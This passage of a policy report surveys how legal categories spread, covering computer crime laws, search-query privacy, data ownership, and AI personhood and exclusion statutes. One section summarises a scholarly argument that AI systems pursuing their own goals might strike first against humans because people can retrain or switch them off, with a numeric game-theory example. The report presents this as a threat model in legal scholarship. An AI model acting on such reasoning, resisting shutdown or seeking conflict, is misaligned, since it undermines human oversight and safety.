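| Computer crime | Florida, 1978 | about 1984 | Vermont, 1999 | 21 | 11% |
| Electronic transactions (uniform act) | California, 1999 | 2001 | Illinois, 2021 | 22 | 29% |
| Breach notification | California, 2002 | 2006 | Alabama, 2018 | 16 | 16% |
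| Software contracts (UCITA) | Virginia, 2000 | never | Maryland, 2000 | under 1 | none |

The three successful laws spread two to ten times as fast as the 3 to 5 percent a year that DellaVigna and Kim measured for ordinary statutes. They are not a fair sample, because researchers remember them for reaching nearly every state. But they shared features that a forecaster could have seen early. Each rule fitted in a few sentences, no industry stood to lose much from it, and legislators could describe the harm without explaining the technology. None gave anyone a new kind of property or a new status.

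Congress passed a computer crime law and a rule on electronic signatures. It has never enacted a general breach notification law, though senators have proposed one since 2003. The fifty states' breach notification laws together came close enough to a national rule that companies could manage without a federal one.

### The software contract law that two states adopted

At its July 1999 meeting, the Uniform Law Commission approved both the electronic transactions act and the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a set of rules for contracts to license software and data. It sent both to state legislatures that year. Forty-nine states adopted the electronic transactions act, but only Virginia and Maryland adopted UCITA, both in 2000.

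UCITA had begun as a revision of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that governs sales of goods in nearly every state. Easterbrook had welcomed that work in 1996 and hoped the drafters would offer companies a menu of standard terms and leave them free to choose others. The drafters did much of what he wanted, and software companies liked the result. Consumer groups, libraries, many state attorneys general and some large business customers thought it favored sellers. They particularly disliked provisions that enforced terms buyers could read only after paying and that let vendors disable software remotely in a dispute. The American Law Institute, the Uniform Law Commission's usual partner on the commercial code, withdrew from the project before the vote.

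Opponents then won laws in Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont to shield residents from contracts that invoked another state's UCITA. The commission gave up promoting the act in 2003.

Software companies needed the statute less because a court had already given them the main thing they wanted. Easterbrook's opinion in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) enforced license terms sealed inside a software box. Atkinson and Morrison trace today's click-to-accept terms to that ruling. The product was a disc of telephone listings, the sort of facts that the Supreme Court had ruled five years earlier were not protected by copyright. The contract thus gave the seller some of the protection that database publishers later failed to get from Congress, but only against people who had agreed to it.

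States quickly adopted uniform acts endorsed by the commission when the rules were short and nobody objected, but endorsement was not enough to win wide adoption for a long act that set sellers against buyers.

### Did anyone propose a privilege for search queries?

People type things into search engines that they would not tell a doctor, but no legislator seems to have introduced a bill to create an evidentiary privilege for search queries, and no appellate court seems to have ruled on one. The existing proposals would provide weaker protection, requiring either that companies delete queries or that police get a warrant before seeing them. A search privilege therefore should not count as a failed proposal in a base rate for the adoption of new legal categories.

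The first fight over search records came in 2006, when the Justice Department was defending Congress's second law against online pornography. To measure how often searches turned up such material, it demanded samples of web addresses and queries from the big search companies. AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo gave it data, but Google fought the demand in court. Judge James Ware ordered Google to hand over 50,000 web addresses but no queries. He raised the users' privacy on his own initiative, but he withheld the queries because they would add little to what the government had and because disclosing them could weaken users' trust in Google. In February 2006 Representative Ed Markey introduced a bill to make websites delete personal data they no longer needed, but it died in committee. In August AOL published some 20 million queries from about 650,000 users, with code numbers in place of their names,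 and reporters soon identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches.

The usual argument for a privilege, that people would otherwise keep silent, is fairly weak for searches. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found only a small drop in searches on sensitive topics after Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance programs in 2013. Most people kept searching, so a privilege would deny courts a great deal of evidence that already exists. The users who would benefit are also scattered and have no organization to lobby for them.

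Several trial judges have treated a search engine's ranking of pages as speech under the First Amendment, which has given Google and other companies protection for the results they display. That right belongs to the company and does not let users keep their search queries out of court.

### Search records and the police

Courts have instead argued about the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant. The central question, which Thomas Cooley raised about telegrams in 1879, is whether people lose their claim to secrecy when they hand a message to a company. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that they do for bank records and the telephone numbers they dial, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court made an exception for records that show where a person's cell phone has been.

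Police who have a suspect can seek an ordinary warrant for that person's searches. The harder cases involve reverse warrants, which police use to find a suspect from a known fact. A keyword warrant requires a company to identify everyone who searched for a particular term, such as the address of a house that later burned down. A geofence warrant requires a company to identify everyone whose phone was near a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes how Google answers keyword warrants. Employees search billions of daily records for the term, remove the account names, and give police a list from which to choose the entries they want identified. Google handles about 400 such warrants a year, according to a 2024 court ruling the report cites.

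Two state supreme courts have considered keyword warrants, and they disagree. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado police investigating a fatal arson asked Google who had searched for the address in the two weeks before the fire, and the results led them to a teenager. The state supreme court held that the Colorado constitution protects users' interest in their search history. It also found the warrant specific enough, because its terms filtered out nearly everything in Google's database, and allowed prosecutors to use the evidence.

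Pennsylvania's court took up the question in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* in December 2025. Police looking for a rapist had asked Google who searched for the victim's name or address shortly before the attack. Someone using an Internet connection at John Kurtz's home had looked up the address twice a few hours before it, and DNA then matched Kurtz to the crime. Three of the seven justices concluded that he had no expectation of privacy in the searches. They reasoned that nobody has to use a search engine, since people can telephone a restaurant or visit a library, and that Google's own policy warns users that it may give data to the police. Three others upheld the conviction because the police had probable cause for the warrant, though one of them added that she would have agreed with the first three about privacy if she had needed to decide. Donohue (2025) dissented in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania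 v. John Edward Kurtz*, arguing that Google is as much a part of daily life as the cell phone and noting that it handles 85 to 90 percent of American searches.

Neither side won a majority on search terms. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025), Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of the Fourth Amendment, calls the question close. He points out that the Colorado judges relied on Google's terms of service to protect users, while the Pennsylvania justices relied on them to deny protection. He thinks such terms should not affect anyone's constitutional rights, which seems right, since hardly anyone reads them.

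The Supreme Court came closer to the issue in June 2026. After a credit union robbery in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant covering a circle of 150 meters around the building, and Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a five-justice majority that police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data, even though it covered only about two hours. In reasoning similar to Cooley's, she compared the records to emails, photographs and calendars, which users regard as private even though they are stored on a company's servers. The Court left the validity of the warrant to the appeals court.

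*Chatrie* was about location data, so lower courts will have to decide whether it covers search queries. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects arguments on both sides but says the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital records in general. A Notre Dame student note, *When Queries Become Clues*, argues that obtaining the queries counts as a search but that a warrant limited to a few terms, places and hours can be valid, which may be the most likely outcome.

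Even that outcome would protect searches much less than a privilege would. Police with a warrant would still get the queries. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private litigants, so a spouse in a divorce can ask a judge to order the other spouse to turn over a search history.

Legislatures have done little more. Utah has statutes restricting both geofence and keyword warrants, and the Congressional Research Service lists bills in Vermont, New York, Missouri, Delaware and California. Google did more than any legislature. It received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Since July 2025 it has stored location histories on users' phones, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer such warrants from that data. The change came before the ruling and protects people whatever the appeals court decides. This illustrates Lessig's point that whoever writes the code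 can settle a question that judges are still debating.

### Why library records did better

The law treats similar information differently when a library holds it. Forty-eight states have statutes that make library records confidential, and the attorneys general of the other two, Hawaii and Kentucky, have issued opinions to the same effect. Florida's statute dates from 1978, the same year as its computer crime law, and most states had one by the end of the 1980s.

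Library records gained legal protection because librarians sought it. In 1970 federal tax agents asked several public libraries who had been borrowing books on explosives. The American Library Association responded with a policy that members should refuse such requests without a court order, and its state chapters took the idea to their legislatures. Librarians were an organized profession with an ethical rule already in place, and they gained nothing by keeping or exploiting the records. Search companies make money partly by analyzing queries, so although they have sometimes fought the government over those queries, they have no reason to campaign for a law that would also limit their own use.

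Most of the library statutes still do not create a privilege. They bar librarians from disclosing a patron's records to a neighbor, or to a police officer without legal papers, but a court order overrides them. Iowa's supreme court held in 1983 that the state's confidentiality law did not defeat a subpoena. The case began when investigators of a series of cattle mutilations wanted to know who had borrowed books on witchcraft. Colorado's supreme court gave readers more protection in 2002, when it refused to let police see a customer's purchases at a Denver bookstore without an unusually strong need for them. A 2011 California law extended some protection to buyers and borrowers of electronic books, but it does not cover search engines.

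A majority of states protected library records within about a decade of the first statute, while one state supreme court and one legislature have protected search histories. Sensitivity can hardly explain the gap, since a search history usually reveals more than library records do.

### Who owns data

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would have decided the case on property grounds. He regarded the location history as an electronic diary that belonged to Chatrie and that Google kept for him, so it counted among the "papers" and "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects. Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that nobody has a property right in where he has been. A California Law Review article written before the decision, *Hey You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!*, also argues for a property approach to reverse warrants. If courts adopted that approach, users would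 have a claim to their search records that did not depend on what judges think people reasonably expect.

The idea of owning data about oneself is much older. Alan Westin, a pioneer of privacy scholarship, suggested in 1967 that the law should treat personal information as property. Lessig argued that a website that can collect information for free has no reason to ask permission. He proposed that the law make individuals the owners of their information and require consent from anyone who wanted to take it, which would give companies an incentive to build software for negotiating over it. He had in mind a standard called P3P, which would let a browser compare a user's preferences with a site's practices. He doubted that companies would adopt it without a change in the law, and he was right. The standard came out in 2002, few sites or browsers made serious use of it, and its sponsors have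 since declared it obsolete.

Critics raised several objections to data ownership. Pamela Samuelson pointed out in 2000 that owners can normally sell property outright and buyers can then resell it, whereas most people who disclose information want to control where it goes next. Critics also argued that consent would become a routine formality, and that much information has no single owner, since a message or a photograph may concern several people. Facts about people are also the subject of speech. Lessig set aside whether a state could constitutionally grant such a right. The Supreme Court made the right harder to defend in 2011, when it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records to drug marketers.

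Some state legislatures have accepted ownership of one narrow kind of data, genetic information. Florida declared in 1992 that the results of a DNA test are the exclusive property of the person tested, and Colorado, Georgia, Louisiana and Alaska have similar provisions. Oregon enacted one in 1995. It removed the provision in 2001 but kept the privacy protections, after researchers and drug companies objected that people might claim a share of discoveries made with their genes. It is unusual for a legislature to create a category and then abolish it, and Oregon did so before many people had come to rely on it.

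The broader bills have failed. In 2019 Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana introduced the Own Your Own Data Act, which would have given each person an exclusive property right in the data they generate on the Internet, but the bill never left committee. The same year Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for a "data dividend", a payment to residents from companies that profit from their information, but no such law followed.

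### Europe's data producer's right

Modern cars and tractors record thousands of measurements about their own operation, most of which are not personal data. In January 2017 the European Commission suggested a "data producer's right", which would let the owner or long-term user of a device decide who could use the data it generated. Copyright did not cover such data, and the court rulings of 2004 had made it doubtful that the European database right did.

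Few people outside the Commission supported the idea. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition argued that exclusive rights exist to encourage production, and that companies were already producing enormous amounts of machine data as a by-product. Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright scholar, warned that a right in raw data would overlap with existing rights and restrict the free use of facts. Others asked who would count as the producer, since a carmaker, a leasing company and a driver could each claim to be one. Business users mostly complained that manufacturers would not give them the data, and a new ownership right could have made access harder.

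The Commission dropped the idea in 2018 and turned to rules on access to data. It proposed the Data Act in February 2022, and the European Union adopted it in December 2023. Most of its rules have applied since September 2025. The owner or renter of a connected product can now see the data it generates and have the manufacturer send that data to someone else, such as an independent repair shop. The recipient may not use the data to build a competing product. Under the act, the database right does not cover data from connected products, so manufacturers cannot use that right to block access.

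One provision of the Data Act comes close to the abandoned producer's right. A manufacturer may use a product's non-personal data only under a contract with the user, so the user can in effect refuse, as the producer's right would have allowed. But users generally give permission when they sign the standard terms, and they get no right enforceable against everyone. By the wording test this report uses, the Data Act created a right of access and rejected a right of ownership.

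### China's three data rights

In December 2022 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a twenty-point data policy that tried to avoid the question of ownership. It distinguishes the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it. For example, a hospital could hold patient records, a software company could process them and a third firm could sell the resulting statistics, without anyone needing to own the records.

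The policy is not a statute, so by itself it does not amount to recognition. The Civil Code provides only that special laws on data will apply where they exist. Shenzhen went further with a local regulation, in force since 2022, that gives companies property interests in products they make by lawfully processing data. In 2025 the national legislature acted on companies' claims by amending the law against unfair competition to forbid taking a rival's lawfully held data by fraud or by breaking through technical barriers, but it did not declare the data to be anyone's property.

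### Access and deletion

While data ownership stalled, a more limited right to see and correct one's own data spread around the world. Congress let Americans see their credit files in 1970, Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, and in 1995 the European Union required its members to grant rights of access and correction. The General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, strengthened the right to have data erased and added a right to move it to another company. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian scholar who tracks these laws, counted 162 countries with a data privacy law by early 2023.

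The American states started late and then moved quickly. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a California real estate developer, gathered enough signatures for a ballot measure on privacy. Technology companies preferred a statute, which the legislature could amend more easily, and Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his measure if legislators passed one in time, which they did within days. The California act lets consumers see the data a business holds about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. Virginia followed in 2021, and by the end of 2024 nineteen states had broad consumer privacy laws with rights of access and deletion.

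That is a hazard of about 7 percent a year from 2018 to 2024, above the usual rate for statutes and close to the rate for strict product liability. At that pace, half the states would have such a law between nine and ten years after California. No state adopted general ownership of personal data over the same period, although its supporters started decades earlier.

Lawmakers can grant rights of access and deletion without deciding who owns a fact or setting a price on it, and companies keep the data until a person objects. This made the rights easier for businesses to accept, and in several states businesses helped write the bills. But each person has to send a separate request to every company, including data brokers that most people have never heard of. California's Delete Act of 2023 lets a resident send one request to every registered broker at once, and brokers had to begin honoring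 those requests in August 2026.

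## Electronic personhood and the laws against it, 2015 to 2026

Electronic personhood would give rights to the technology itself, whereas most of the proposals so far would have given them to people or companies. A legal person is an entity, human or not, that can hold rights and duties in its own name. In 2016 a committee of the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might one day qualify. No legislature has accepted the idea, and four American states have instead passed exclusion laws, which declare in advance that an AI system cannot be a legal person.

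### How corporations, ships and rivers became persons

A legal person can own property, make contracts and go to court, but the law can grant some of these powers without the others. A corporation, whose directors speak for it, has most of them but cannot vote or marry. The SAN news report *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* traces corporate personhood to an 1886 Supreme Court case about a railroad's taxes. That case concerned constitutional protection, but corporations had already owned property and sued in their own names for centuries. Investors wanted the status because it let them pool money and limit their losses, and people injured by a company gained a defendant with assets.

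The law treats ships as persons mainly when they are defendants. In American maritime law, a person harmed by a ship can sue the ship itself. A marshal seizes it, the owner usually comes to court to defend it, and a judge can order its sale to pay the claim. In the 1860s the Supreme Court held the steamship *China* liable for sinking another vessel, although New York law had forced the ship to take aboard the pilot who was at fault. English judges also used to describe the ship as the defendant, but in 1997 the House of Lords dropped that fiction and treated such a suit as a claim against the owner.

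Rivers became legal persons because people who lived beside them wanted to protect them. The Māori tribes of the Whanganui River had pressed claims against New Zealand's government since the 1870s. Parliament settled those claims in March 2017 with an act that made the river a legal person, represented by two people, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government. Spain's parliament gave the same status to the Mar Menor, a polluted lagoon, in 2022, after more than 600,000 people signed a petition.

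In March 2017, a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand, acting on its own, declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons and named state officials as their guardians. The state government objected that it might have to pay for flood damage, and the Supreme Court of India suspended the ruling within four months.

| Entity | Who asked | Who speaks for it | What the status covers |
|---|---|---|---|
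| Corporation | investors | directors | nearly all private rights and duties |
| Ship (American law) | injured parties, unpaid suppliers | the owner | liability, up to the ship's value |
| Whanganui River | Māori tribes of the river | two appointed guardians | rights and duties, used to protect the river |
| Robot (European proposal) | a parliamentary committee | nobody specified | liability for damage |

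In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed that natural objects should have rights and that guardians should enforce them. In 2014, 42 years later, New Zealand's Parliament made a former national park a legal person, the first natural object to gain that status by national statute. Each successful case had two advantages that robots lacked: an organized group that wanted the status for its own purposes, and a human who could answer for the entity in court.

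### The European Parliament and electronic persons

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots in 2015, and the group delivered a draft report on 31 May 2016, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the committee. In the study, the French law professor Nathalie Nevejans advised members to drop the idea of personhood for robots, but they kept it.

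The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution that the full Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017, explained that a robot that learns from experience might do harm that nobody could have foreseen, so a victim could not show that the robot's maker, owner or user was at fault. Product liability law would not always help, because the victim had to prove that the robot was defective.

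Members listed several remedies: compulsory insurance of the kind that drivers buy, a compensation fund, limited liability for companies that paid into the fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last was to give the most sophisticated robots a legal status "in the long run" as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament asked the European Commission only to explore these options when it assessed future legislation. In the same resolution, members agreed that responsibility had to lie with a human for the time being.

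The European Parliament's own records give different counts of the vote. *Saadikud soovivad uusi robootikat käsitlevaid õigusnorme* (2017), an Estonian press release the Parliament issued on the day of the vote, gives 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions, as does Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. The Parliament's legislative database gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. The first count is more likely, since two reports from the time agree on it, and the majority was wide either way. The dispute in the chamber was mostly about employment, and Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who wrote the report, was disappointed despite the result because a coalition of center and right-wing parties had removed her passages on jobs.

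The Commission could decline but had to give its reasons. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, lists the Commission's formal response, and no proposal on personhood followed. In April 2018, 156 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics from 14 countries sent the Commission an open letter opposing the idea, and more signed later. They wrote that its supporters overrated what robots could do and were too influenced by science fiction. They also argued that none of the three existing legal models suited robots. Treating a robot like a human being would give it human rights, while a corporation has humans who direct it, and a trust, in which one person manages property for another, needs a human trustee.

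The letter does not quite address the resolution, in which members had suggested a legal status closer to that of a ship, an entity with a fund that exists only to pay claims. The better objection is that the fund would be enough without personhood. If manufacturers must insure their robots, the insurer can pay the victim whether or not the law calls the robot a person.

A Commission expert group reached the same view in November 2019 and advised that liability rules did not require personhood. On 20 October 2020 the Parliament itself rejected the idea in two resolutions. In the one on civil liability, passed by 626 votes to 25, it stated that AI systems did not need legal personality. In the one on intellectual property, it called personality for AI inappropriate and expressed concern about the effect on human creators. Electronic personhood had been under consideration in Brussels for less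 than four and a half years. The European Union later dealt with part of the problem by extending product liability to software.

### Software as inventor or author

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, sought a narrower legal status for DABUS, an AI system he had built. He said it had devised a food container and a flashing emergency light without human help. From 2018 he and Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey in England, filed patent applications around the world that named DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner. This was not full personhood, since DABUS would have owned nothing, but being an inventor has legal consequences because ownership of an invention normally derives from its inventor.

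| Place | Latest main decision on DABUS | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent office, July 2021 | Granted, without examining the question |
| European Patent Office | Board of Appeal, December 2021 | Refused |
| Australia | Full Federal Court, April 2022 | Refused, reversing a trial judge |
| United States | Federal Circuit, August 2022 | Refused |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court, December 2023 | Refused |
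| South Korea | Seoul High Court, May 2024 | Refused |
| Germany | Federal Court of Justice, June 2024 | Refused, but Thaler may be named |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court, January 2025 | Refused |
| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court, June 2025 | Refused, but Thaler may be named |

Thaler won in court only once, in Australia in July 2021. Justice Jonathan Beach reasoned that "inventor", like "computer" or "dishwasher", can mean either a person or a thing that does the job. Five appeals judges overturned his decision nine months later, holding that the right to a patent has to begin with a human being. In Britain, Thaler argued that he owned the invention just as a farmer owns the calf of his cow. The Supreme Court held that this rule applies only to tangible property, which an invention is not.

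South Africa's grant does not count here as recognition because it was neither a statute nor a court ruling. It is often described as a first, but the country's patent office checks only whether the paperwork is in order.

Only Thaler was paying lawyers to establish that a machine could be an inventor. The German and Swiss rulings show why the claim had so little support from industry. The courts let Thaler name himself as inventor even though an AI had produced the result, because he had built the AI and started it. A company that uses AI in research can usually find an employee who did at least that much, and it loses nothing by naming that employee as the inventor.

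His copyright claim also failed. In 2018 he applied to register an image, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing a computer system as its author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The judges pointed to parts of the Copyright Act that make sense only for humans, such as a term of protection that depends on the author's lifespan. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

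Britain's 1988 copyright act protects computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats the person who made the arrangements for creating the work as the author, and gives the machine no legal status.

These refusals are better counted as one idea that failed in every court that finally ruled on it than as nine independent failures. One man brought all the cases with one legal team, and most of the statutes used similar words. Each refusal also makes the next claim harder, and after the British, German and American decisions, only a new statute could easily change the answer in those countries.

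### Companies run by software

Software has come closest to personhood through company law. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose members hold digital tokens and whose rules run as programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Most early DAOs had no legal form, so their members risked being treated as partners, each personally liable for everything the group owed. In 2023, federal judges in California allowed claims based on this kind of theory to proceed against two DAOs.

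Vermont passed a law for blockchain-based limited liability companies in 2018. In 2021 Wyoming let a DAO register as a limited liability company and state in its founding papers that an algorithm, not its members, would manage it. Tennessee followed in 2022 and Utah in 2023. Promoters had sought the laws to attract business, and the legislatures mostly adapted existing company forms, so these statutes extended an old category. The company is the legal person, and human members still own it even when software manages it.

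Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that existing law would let an AI control a limited liability company. Someone could form the company, write an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The program would have no rights of its own, but it would control a company that did. Critics replied that many state statutes dissolve a company left without members, usually after about 90 days. No court has tested the arrangement.

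The exclusion laws leave this gap open, even in Tennessee and Utah, which have both kinds of statute. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that the laws do not address whether agents that are not persons can run a corporation.

### The exclusion laws

The American bans on AI personhood began as a reaction to efforts to give nature legal rights. In 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, granted such rights to Lake Erie, but a federal judge struck down the measure the next year. Florida barred its local governments from granting rights to nature in 2020. Idaho's House Bill 720, which Representative Tammy Nichols introduced in 2022, went further and denied personhood to environmental elements, animals, inanimate objects and AI. It took effect that July, five months before the release of ChatGPT. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023.

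Utah's 2024 law has a longer list of eleven categories, which includes plants, weather and atmospheric gases as well as AI. Legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied all eleven into their own bills, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, a Regulatory Review essay by Tony Rost, who runs an organization concerned with AI consciousness. The Washington bill came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, and its sponsor was attacking what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda".

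Since 2025 most sponsors have aimed their bills directly at AI, and of these bills only Tennessee's has become law. Its House sponsor filed it in February 2025, and it waited a year in a subcommittee. By January 2026 the sponsors were citing robot chief executives, chatbots as election candidates, and suicides among people attached to AI companions (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). The Senate passed it 26 to 6 on 6 April and the House 93 to 2 two days later (dates from AI Law Wiki, *Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026*, 2026). As introduced, the bill also excluded machines from the legal meaning of "life", but the summary of the enacted text on FastDemocracy, a bill tracker, mentions only "person". The bill became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April, almost fifteen months after filing.

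Oklahoma's bill had even stronger support in its first chamber but failed. Representative Cody Maynard's House Bill 3546 passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026. Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April, when the bill was still waiting for a floor vote, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it stalled in the Senate with Maynard's two other AI bills. He may try again, but he can file only eight bills a year. The Arizona bill on AI conversations and the federal shield bills also failed after winning similar majorities.

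By September 2026, AI Frontiers reports, legislators had introduced exclusion bills in twelve states, and four of the bills had become law. No fifth had passed by early December, when most legislatures were out of session. After Idaho, three of the remaining 49 states adopted a law in four years, a hazard of about 1.6 percent a year. That is at most about half the usual rate for statutes that spread, although many successful laws also started slowly. Most sponsors have been Republicans, but in September a Kentucky Democrat, Representative Adrielle Camuel, announced a bill that would also stop defendants from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). If more Democrats sponsor such bills, the laws may avoid the partisan limit that has stopped others from spreading further.

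Pending bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would go beyond legal status and declare AI systems non-sentient. Wisconsin's would also bar them from marrying. None of the four enacted laws depends on a finding about sentience.

Sponsors give two main reasons, one religious or moral and the other about liability. The Ohio sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, says that only humans bear the image of God, and Nichols told the law professor Sital Kalantry that natural rights come from the Creator, "not algorithms". On liability, Maynard told SAN he wants to make sure that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI".

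Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, finds the moral reason for denying AI personhood inconsistent. Legislators in Idaho and Utah told her or their colleagues that a person is a human being, and both states protect embryos on that ground, yet their laws excluding AI from personhood preserve it for corporations. A sponsor could reply that corporate personhood is a legal convenience that humans control, but this would concede that personhood can be granted for convenience. The question for AI would then be whether the convenience is worth having.

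These laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no rights. The laws mainly stop state judges from recognizing AI personhood on their own. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which sues on behalf of captive animals, has challenged Utah's law on the ground that the legislature took over a decision that belongs to the courts. The case was pending in mid-2026, according to Rost's essay.

### Arguments for personhood

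*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes the best-known practical argument for AI rights. They assume future systems will pursue long-term goals, some of which conflict with human goals. Such a system has reason to strike first because it cannot lawfully keep anything it earns and people can retrain it or switch it off at will. Humans can see this, so they also have reason to strike first.

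Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side, destroying the other without a fight is worth 4, being destroyed is worth 0 and open conflict is worth 1. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so both sides attack and end up with 1. If trade adds 2 a year to each side for ten years, provided neither attacks, peace is worth 23 and a successful attack is still worth only 4. But attacking is still the better response to an attack, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

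Trade of this kind requires enforceable promises, so Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue over injuries, as corporations do. They think that a right against cruel treatment, like the one the law gives animals, would do little for safety, because it gives the AI no stake in continuing to deal with people. The argument is weakest for the most capable systems, which may need little that humans can sell and may expect to gain more by taking everything than by trading. Salib and Goldstein answer that even a far more capable party gains by leaving some work to others. That is true of trade in general, but it does not guarantee that people would earn enough from that work to live on.

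AI Frontiers adds that penalizing AI agents could address harm that no human is to blame for. If an autonomous agent commits a fraud that its maker could not have foreseen, a court might find nobody at fault. An agent with assets could pay, and a judge could cut off its access to computing power. Like fines on corporations, these penalties do not require the agent to feel anything. But corporations act through humans who fear prison, and AI agents would not.

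A separate argument for personhood rests on moral status. Some philosophers, including Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, think that AI systems might be or become conscious, and a conscious being may deserve protection for its own sake. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate put the odds of AI systems having inner experience of some kind within ten years at 25 to 30 percent. Nobody has a reliable test for this. If these estimates are even roughly right, the possibility should be taken seriously, but the law could protect AI systems from abuse without giving them the power to own property or sign contracts.

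### Arguments against it, and against deciding now

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published the main case against electronic personhood in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make software a person, since personhood is a legal tool, but ask whether this would serve the humans the law exists to protect. They expect the status to be used mostly to avoid liability. A company could put a risky activity in the name of a robot with no money, and people harmed by the activity would win judgments that nobody paid. They cite the International Tin Council, an organization of governments with its own legal personality. It ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds, and British courts held that creditors could not collect from the member states.

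Supporters of electronic personhood propose requiring each AI to carry insurance or hold a minimum sum of money. Kalantry doubts that developers would set aside enough, and notes that an injured person would be better off suing the developer, which has more money. Courts can hold a company's owners liable for its debts, but they seldom do. California has addressed liability more directly, with a law that bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

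Much of the dispute depends on whether someone solvent can be held liable for what the system does. For today's commercial models a company nearly always can be, so personhood could only help that company avoid liability. Bryson and her coauthors are right to oppose personhood in those cases. The argument for personhood is stronger for agents whose owners have vanished or lost control of them, but a court would struggle to collect from such an agent too.

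Granting AI personhood also carries risks. An AI that can own property can accumulate it. Because software is easy to copy, a company could create a million legal persons overnight and overwhelm any system that counts them, such as an election.

AI Frontiers' commentary concludes that today's language models should probably not be legal persons. It still opposes the exclusion laws, because a broad ban also rules out narrow statuses that nobody has designed yet, such as one that imposes duties without giving rights. Legislators worried about AI systems marrying, voting or holding bank accounts could ban only those things.

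Rost objects that the exclusion laws provide no way to reverse them. He warns that officials may treat a scientific question as closed, as they did after 1996, when Congress told the Centers for Disease Control not to promote gun control. That law did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96 percent. The comparison is loose, since the exclusion laws do not address research budgets. Rost also overstates when he writes that the laws settle personhood permanently, because a later legislature can repeal them by an ordinary vote. AI systems, however, have no voters of their own to ask for repeal.

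He proposes a clause that would end the ban after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or one that would require them to review it if a body such as the National Academies reported that the science had changed. With either clause, the ban would still stop companies from blaming their software in the meantime. None of the four states included either clause.

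## Privilege for conversations with AI, 2025 to 2026

An AI privilege would keep people's conversations with chatbots out of court. It would protect users without changing the legal status of the AI systems. Its best-known supporter is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He raised the idea in June 2025, after a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to stop deleting users' chats. Altman wrote that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor" (quoted in Willison 2025). The order ended in October, with some exceptions.

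In July 2025 Altman told the comedian Theo Von that if someone confided in ChatGPT and a lawsuit followed, "we could be required to produce that" (Kumar, 2025, *Not covered under legal privilege*). In September Altman announced in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that OpenAI was asking policymakers to give AI conversations the same protection as medical and legal ones.

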